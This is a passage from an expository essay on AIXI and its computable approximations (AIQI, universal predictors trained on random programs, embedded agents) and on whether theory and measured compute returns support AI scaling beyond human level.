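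For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's conditions require looking 66 cycles ahead, keeping 104 series, dividing rewards into at least 1,000 levels, and acting at random in at most one cycle in a thousand. The theorem does not specify how long convergence takes, but the proof gives an indication. It relies on random actions to test plans that the agent would not otherwise try, here up to 39 steps long. With two actions, the proof applies only once the prediction error has fallen below about 10^(−129). AIQI may do well much earlier, but as plans get longer, the experience that the proof requires grows exponentially, instead of the computation.

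The guarantee also does not imply a high Legg–Hutter score, because an agent can meet this standard inside a trap. If one of two actions leads to "hell", an agent that acts at random in one cycle out of a thousand will enter it after about 2,000 cycles on average.

AIQI also does worse than AIXI when it has to learn from another agent's behaviour. Kim and Lee describe an environment in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing action 1 throughout a round, 0 for starting with action 1 and then switching, and 0.3 for starting with any other action. Suppose the other agent sticks with action 1 in only 15% of the rounds it starts that way. AIQI learns to expect a reward of 0.15 from starting with action 1, which is less than 0.3, so it avoids doing so. An agent with a model of the environment can predict that it would get 1 by choosing action 1 throughout.

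Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Both used context tree weighting, but AIQI had no tree search, so it made each decision much faster and earned more reward in the same running time. But MC-AIXI ran only 200 simulations per decision in rock-paper-scissors and 40 in the grid, whereas Veness and colleagues had used 5,000 and 500 to get close to optimal play. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more compute.

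Self-AIXI and AIQI avoid an exhaustive search over plans, but neither is practical in its universal form. A mixture of all computable environments or predictors is as uncomputable as ξ, and a bounded version that runs every program up to length l still has a factor of 2^l in its running time.

### Training networks on the outputs of random programs

A neural network might remove that factor too. One can run many random programs in advance and train a network to predict their outputs, instead of running every program for each prediction.

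In theory, this leads to the universal predictor. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program prints the string x, and q(x) the probability that the network gives it. Training reduces the network's average log loss, which is

$$\mathbb E_p[-\log_2 q(x)]=\mathbb E_p[-\log_2 p(x)]+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second, D, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only if q equals p, so a network that predicts with p has the lowest possible loss. If coin flips choose the programs, p is the universal prior, apart from a correction for programs that stop printing.

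For example, suppose that half of the training strings are 010101…, a quarter are 011011…, and a quarter are 000000…. Of the strings that begin with 01, two thirds continue with 0, so a network that minimises its loss learns to give 0 a probability of 2/3 after 01. A Bayesian predictor would reach the same answer by eliminating the program that outputs 000000… and reweighting the other two, but the network has no list of programs to go through.

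Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks on data generated by random programs in a variant of BF, the language used for the AIQ test. They used simple recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more durable memory), networks with an added stack or tape, and transformers, in three sizes each. Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better. Training on programs also helped to some extent with other kinds of sequences, such as those generated by suffix trees. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, found the same improvement with scale. He also found that networks trained first on random computations then learned from real data faster and generalised better.

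These experiments show that networks can learn something general from random programs, and that larger networks did better over the range tested. They do not measure how close any network came to the universal prior, because nobody can compute that prior.

### When a network would approach the universal prior

A trained network could converge to the universal prior only if several things grew without limit, including the running time of the programs that produce its training data. If those programs are stopped after t steps, the network can learn only what they print by then, and the time needed to include slow programs grows as fast as the busy beaver function.

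The amount of training data also has to grow with program length. A particular 80-bit program turns up only about once in 10^24 samples, so a network that only memorised what it saw would need a training set that grows as 2^l, where l is the program's length in bits. A network can do better if programs have parts in common, because it can learn to predict a loop or a counter from many short programs and recognise it in a longer one. How much of the 2^l factor this removes is an empirical question.

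The network must also be large enough and able to compute for long enough before each prediction. At any fixed size it is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument it fails on some computable sequence. If a 100,000-bit script can reproduce the network's training, including the random numbers, the network's complexity is at most about 100,000 bits, even if it has a trillion weights. By Legg's theorem, it then fails on some sequence only slightly more complex than that. Training data recorded from the world can raise this limit, because such data need not have a short description.

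A predictor with a low average loss could also have a large error in a particular environment. By Li and Teng's result, an average gap of only 0.001 bits from the universal predictor allows an error as high as about 1,000 in a 20-bit environment.

Finally, the training method has to find the best network. The argument from log loss describes the network that training would find if it reached the minimum. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, but nobody has proved that it reaches the minimum in general. Orseau and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that the usual convergence proofs require a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss is almost never convex in the network's weights.

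"Levin Tree Search with Context Models" uses context models partly because they make the loss convex, so training provably converges to the best policy of that kind for the solutions it is given. The proof does not cover new puzzles or policies that context models cannot express. Brute force converges to the universal prior but requires a prohibitive amount of computation. Neural networks require far less and can express far more than context models, but there is no comparable theorem that a larger network or longer training will bring the predictor closer to the universal prior.

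## The argument from AIXI to continued gains from scaling

Even without a convergence theorem for neural networks, Genewein and colleagues think that the theory of AIXI gives some reason to expect AI to keep improving with more compute, even past human level. Their case comes down to four steps:

1. Intelligence is a continuum. The Legg–Hutter score has an upper end, which AIXI reaches, and nothing in its definition makes human level a special point.
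2. Computable algorithms approach this upper end as they get more compute.
3. Training a large predictor on a wide range of data resembles one of these algorithms.
4. There is therefore no known theoretical barrier at human level, and current methods might lead well beyond it.

Genewein and colleagues define a human-level system as one about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Their threshold for superintelligence is much higher: a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010. AIXI is higher still on the same scale. They do not try to calculate scores and use the scale only to give "more intelligent" a definite meaning.

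The third step combines several results about learned predictors. Self-AIXI and AIQI use a predictor for most of what AIXI does, and a network could in principle learn universal prediction from the outputs of random programs. A network that lowers its log loss also compresses its data better, so Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from across the internet, as a version of universal compression with limited resources. Adding planning would turn the predictor into an agent, for example by letting the model search through possible answers before giving one.

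Genewein and colleagues attach many conditions to this argument. The networks must be expressive enough to represent good solutions, and the training methods must be powerful enough to find them. Today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. Brute force fails in virtually every domain that is not a toy, including chess. They concede that the compute it needs grows rapidly, but they give no rate or proof. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine, and they call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

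### What the theory can prove about human level

The first two steps do support the claim that some computable agent can exceed human level on the Legg–Hutter scale, unless people already score as high as AIXI. A bounded agent that shares the score's reference machine falls short of AIXI by at most the omitted weight, so it outscores a person once that weight is smaller than the gap between the person's score and AIXI's.

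The proof doesn't give the budget at which this happens, because nobody knows the gap. Take the simple prior from earlier, which gives all programs of length j a combined weight of 1/(j(j+1)). If the gap is 0.01, the agent has to include programs of up to about 100 bits, of which there are about 10^30. If the gap is 0.001, it has to include programs of up to about 1,000 bits, of which there are about 10^301. The universal prior is less favourable than this one.

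Growth in compute does little to close such a distance. Going from 100 bits to 1,000 would take about 270 years at 3.3 bits a year, the rate if effective compute grows tenfold each year, and about 470 years at 1.9 bits a year, the rate without better algorithms. A decade of tenfold yearly growth multiplies compute by ten billion and adds 33 bits, about four characters of ordinary text. If the agent instead used all the extra compute for planning, with 4 actions and 16 percepts, it could look five steps further ahead.

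Better guidance changes this rate far more than better hardware does. Suppose a solver chooses among four actions at each step and, under the bound for Levin tree search, has just enough compute to find solutions of 20 actions. Ten times the compute lets it find solutions only one action longer if its policy is uniform, but 16 actions longer if its policy gives each right action a probability of 0.9.

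Genewein and colleagues accept most of this. They think scaling would be enough in theory, but that naive algorithms would very quickly need a prohibitive amount of compute. "No barrier" in the fourth step therefore means only that no theorem limits intelligence to the human level. The existence of people shows that human-level intelligence is possible with a feasible amount of compute, but no similar example shows how much compute a much higher score would need.

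### Averaging over all computable worlds

Another objection, which Genewein and colleagues raise themselves, is that people want AI systems to be useful in the one world they live in. A system's score may be a poor guide to that usefulness. Suppose the tasks people care about hold a millionth of the total weight. A system that went from failing all of them to doing them perfectly would raise its score by at most 0.000001, while another might gain 0.01 in environments nobody cares about.

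One reply is to change the weights. The inequality for the omitted weight holds for any set of weights that add up to at most 1, so one could give most of the weight to tasks that people care about now or will care about later. An agent that planned with those weights would still approach the best possible average. Genewein and colleagues prefer shifting the weights to removing the other environments, which would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Choosing a different reference machine is one way to shift them, but someone still has to know which environments deserve more weight.

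As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it. The training data would in effect determine the prior. This is sensible, but it makes the choice of yardstick depend on the argument's third step, the claim that pretraining resembles universal prediction.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that a specialised method, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. But as the set of tasks widens towards all computable ones, AIXI must eventually do better if it has seen the same training data. This supports placing AIXI at the top of the scale of intelligence, but it doesn't show how wide the set has to be, and the set of tasks that matter to people may be too narrow.

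Progress along a smooth scale can also be very uneven. Two agents with the same score can be good at different tasks, and Genewein and colleagues expect that the abilities of real systems may be jagged compared with people's. Their definition of superintelligence requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest, which a high average does not ensure, as the toy case at the beginning showed.

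The first step also assumes that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. Most researchers accept this, though the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate.

### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI is separate from its environment. It sends actions and receives percepts, and the environment cannot otherwise affect the calculation that chooses those actions. But any real agent runs on hardware that is part of its environment. AIXI also cannot consider the possibility that its environment contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable.

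*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces environments with "universes" that also contain the agent. The agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, so it can learn that other agents resemble it. The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always gains by defecting, so two copies of it both defect and get 1 each. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so both copies cooperate and get 3 each.

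The agent at the top of the scale may therefore depend on how the theory places agents in the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a different ideal agent, which uses a reflective oracle to consider all computable universes and others that contain agents like itself. Such agents converge to policies that are each nearly the best according to the agent's own beliefs. This is a weaker property than earning the highest possible reward, so the new agent doesn't simply replace AIXI at the top of a single scale.

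A second difficulty is that AIXI has unlimited computing power, while a real agent always has less capacity than the world that contains it. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study this in *The World Is Bigger!*, using worlds that can run any program by applying the same local rule everywhere. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of this grid. A patch of n cells has at most 2^n states, so there are patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. A larger patch can produce more of them, but it is still smaller than the grid.

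This does not mean that added capacity stops helping. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure they call interactivity:

$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

The first term is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour, including what it observes. The second is the length of the shortest program that prints this behaviour when given the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action has a low value because its future is simple, and so does an agent that follows coin flips, because its past does not help to predict its future. A high value requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits the highest value it can reach, that more capacity always allows a higher value, and that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

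These theorems, which apply to agents inside the world, support the idea that intelligence has no natural ceiling at human level. But interactivity is not the same as reward, and Lewandowski and colleagues describe its link with the ability to adapt as speculative. Their experiments also show that capacity alone is not enough. They trained networks that observed only their own actions and had to choose actions they could predict well if they kept learning, but badly if they stopped. Standard deep nonlinear networks could not keep this up, but deep linear networks could, even though they can express much less. The linear networks also did considerably better with more layers.

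### Whether pretraining approximates universal prediction

A network trained perfectly on internet text would learn the distribution of human writing, not the universal prior, which it would learn from the outputs of random programs. If a network is trained only on the sequences 010101…, 011011… and 000000…, nothing in the training data would lead it to give 001001… any probability, whereas the universal prior gives some weight to every computable sequence.

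Defenders of the argument reply that predicting internet text involves a vast range of tasks. A network can better predict the next line of a proof or the next move in a recorded chess game if it does some of the reasoning behind it. A network trained on enough kinds of text might therefore learn methods that also work on other tasks. The experiments with random programs make this plausible but do not prove it.

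AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a network's architecture and training method together. A finished language model corresponds to an AIXI that has already seen the same training data, and a fair test would count everything both learn afterwards.

Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, suggests that training on human concepts may confine AI systems to those concepts. Genewein and colleagues consider a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with the text limited to the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity. It is also unclear whether AIXI could do so from the text alone. Its prior includes programs that simulate relativistic physics, but the text would contain few observations that favour them over shorter programs. AIXI would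 have to collect better evidence through its actions. On this reading, the obstacle is more a lack of data than a failure of prediction. More compute can make up for missing data where a good simulator exists, but not where collecting the data requires building a new instrument, such as a telescope.

Lerchner himself argues for a stronger claim, that computation cannot discover basic new concepts without an experiencing agent that connects symbols to physical reality. This claim is hard to reconcile with the second step, because approximations of AIXI consist only of computation, and the theorems about their predictions don't require such an agent.

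Ordinary text may also run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. Models can write more, but some evidence suggests that repeatedly training them on their own unfiltered output makes them stop improving or get worse. Searching for better answers and training on those may avoid the problem, as it did for AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. The rules of those games determine who has won, but many other tasks have no such way to check an answer.

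The most serious difficulty is that the assumptions that make a network efficient can also limit it. They reduce the number of hypotheses to search and the data needed to choose among them, but if they exclude the right hypothesis, no amount of compute will find it. MC-AIXI is a simple example, because its suffix trees learned quickly but could not represent most programs. Genewein and colleagues expect scaling to help models only up to a point, after which progress will need new ideas. They see a similar limit when current models spend more computation on each answer, because performance soon levels off.

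Researchers have so far found ways around many such limits, and Genewein and colleagues think that current methods might develop fairly smoothly to human level and beyond. That is a forecast about research, and the theory of AIXI does not help much with it.

The theory also cannot generally predict how good a feasible approximation will be. A string with a complexity of 1,000 bits might have a 50-bit description that captures most of its pattern, or it might have no useful description much shorter than 1,000 bits. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the quality of the best description of each length, but Genewein and colleagues note that the only way to find out what it is is to run the programs. They conclude that forecasts of what AI systems can do must start with measurements.

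### Measured returns on computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with performance in five fields. They found that in each field, linear improvement required exponential growth in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
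| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The chess data are the most convincing. They run from the first full chess program in 1957 to a 2019 champion. Deep Blue's engineers had independently estimated a gain of 200 Elo points for every tenfold increase in speed. Returns diminish partly because the number of possible lines of play grows exponentially with depth, as it does when AIXI plans by brute force.

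The other results vary in quality. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein structure and found usable figures on computing power for only five systems. They planned to study four oil companies but dropped three for lack of reliable data. The BP figure also depends on an adjustment for drilling becoming harder as the easy locations run out.

In February 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly wrote that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources brings the same gain. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, intelligence would rise by a constant amount each year.

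Such a law would make progress fairly resistant to a slowdown in spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if investment stopped growing, hardware and algorithms alone would still improve efficiency at least fourfold a year, and a fourfold increase brings 60% of the gain of a tenfold one. If algorithms also stopped improving, hardware's factor of 1.5 a year would bring only 18%. Developers would then have to multiply their spending by almost seven every year to reach a tenfold increase. At that rate, one billion dollars becomes about two trillion in four years. Thompson and colleagues also warn that progress in many fields becomes very expensive once computing stops getting cheaper.

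### How the scale shapes the curve

Whether a gain looks linear depends partly on the units. The Elo scale is logarithmic, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one. The 242 points gained from ten times the computing power therefore multiply the odds against a fixed opponent by about four. In the same chess data, the rating rises with the logarithm of computing power, while the odds rise as a power of it, with an exponent of about 0.6. The rating suggests diminishing returns, but a program with ten times the computing power of its predecessor can expect about 80% of the points against it, however strong the predecessor is.

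The weather data show a similar problem. The error of three-day forecasts had fallen to 3.0 °F by 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power removes another 0.33 °F, nine more such increases would bring the error almost to zero, and a tenth would make it negative, which is impossible. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 8%. It fits the past data almost as well, explaining 92% of the variation instead of 94%, but it predicts an error of 1.4 °F after nine increases.

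AI benchmarks have a maximum score too, so researchers increasingly combine many of them into one scale, a method known as benchmark stitching. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index of this kind. Suppose each step on such a scale triples a model's odds of success at a task. Three steps then raise its success rate from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96%. The index rises in a straight line, the success rate levels off, and the odds grow exponentially, although all three describe the same models. A straight line on an index therefore shows steady progress in the index's own units, but not whether intelligence grows linearly.

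### Better algorithms and more compute

A trend over time also combines the gains from more compute with the gains from better algorithms. Chess programs used about 38% more computing power each year, or about ten times as much every seven years. If faster hardware added 120 Elo points in each seven-year period and better algorithms added another 122, a graph of rating against computing power would perfectly fit a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase, although faster hardware produced only about half of that gain.

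Thompson and colleagues attribute 12% of the variation in chess performance to factors other than computing power, such as better algorithms. But they cite a study finding that a modern chess program running on a single personal computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Deep Blue, a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second, reached that level a few years later. So algorithms must have contributed much more than 12%, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing power implicitly includes the algorithmic changes needed to use that power.

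They argue that computing power causes improvement, because engineers test this directly. American weather forecasters, for example, can let a calculation that normally takes one hour run for two and check whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that more compute helps, but they do not show how much of the long-term trend is due to compute.

The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to data from Epoch AI that Genewein and colleagues cite. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three a year, and one estimate for recent models is a factor of six. Over ten years, a threefold improvement a year multiplies efficiency by about 59,000, and a sixfold improvement by about 60 million. "Effective compute" counts these savings as extra hardware, so on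 a graph of ability against effective compute, every new idea appears as more compute.

The second step of the argument from AIXI concerns a fixed algorithm that receives more compute, so a trend that also includes better algorithms is only weak evidence for it, however steady. Scaling laws are a better test, because they compare smaller and larger models of the same family. Genewein and colleagues report that these laws have predicted the performance of much larger models remarkably well, but have failed in some other settings. The laws describe how a model's prediction error falls over the range tested, and do not show that the error would approach that of a universal predictor.

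Genewein and colleagues also cite the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which found that progress on many benchmarks had sped up. They take this as a sign that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly over time. If returns are logarithmic, compute or algorithms must have improved at an accelerating rate. The returns may also be better than logarithmic, or the benchmarks may exaggerate progress in the middle of their range, where a small improvement in ability can change many answers.

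### Faster thinking and more copies

More compute can also make an agent faster without making it more intelligent. Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he imagines digital minds that live in a simulated world and keep gaining computing power. As Genewein and colleagues retell it, if these minds and their world speed up together, the only change they notice may be that the world outside seems to slow down. An outside observer would see their civilisation advance faster.

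The Legg–Hutter score reflects the inside view because it counts rewards per cycle, not per second. An agent that runs a thousand times faster gets the same score if it makes the same decisions. It can raise its score only by using the extra computation to choose better actions, and a thousand times more computation lets a brute-force search cover programs only about ten bits longer.

Running many copies of a system raises the same issue. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, anyone who can run one human-level system will be able to run ten thousand of them four years later. That increase in compute gives a brute-force agent 13 bits. But ten thousand systems working together, never tiring and able to share what they learn, might do what no single one could. Genewein and colleagues think this is how scaling alone could lead to superintelligence, even if individual systems never advanced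 beyond human level.

This part of Genewein and colleagues' case does not need AIXI, because it relies on the ease of copying software and on the example of human organisations, which achieve more than their members could alone. They think it implausible, though not impossible, that progress would stop exactly at human level. They consider it more likely, with low confidence, that AI either levels off below that level or moves fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence.

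It is an open question which tasks large groups of similar systems would do well. People in organisations benefit from having different skills, and copies of one model may lack that variety. Coordination also takes more effort as a group grows. And some research is limited by how long chemical reactions or biological experiments take, which adding researchers does not change.
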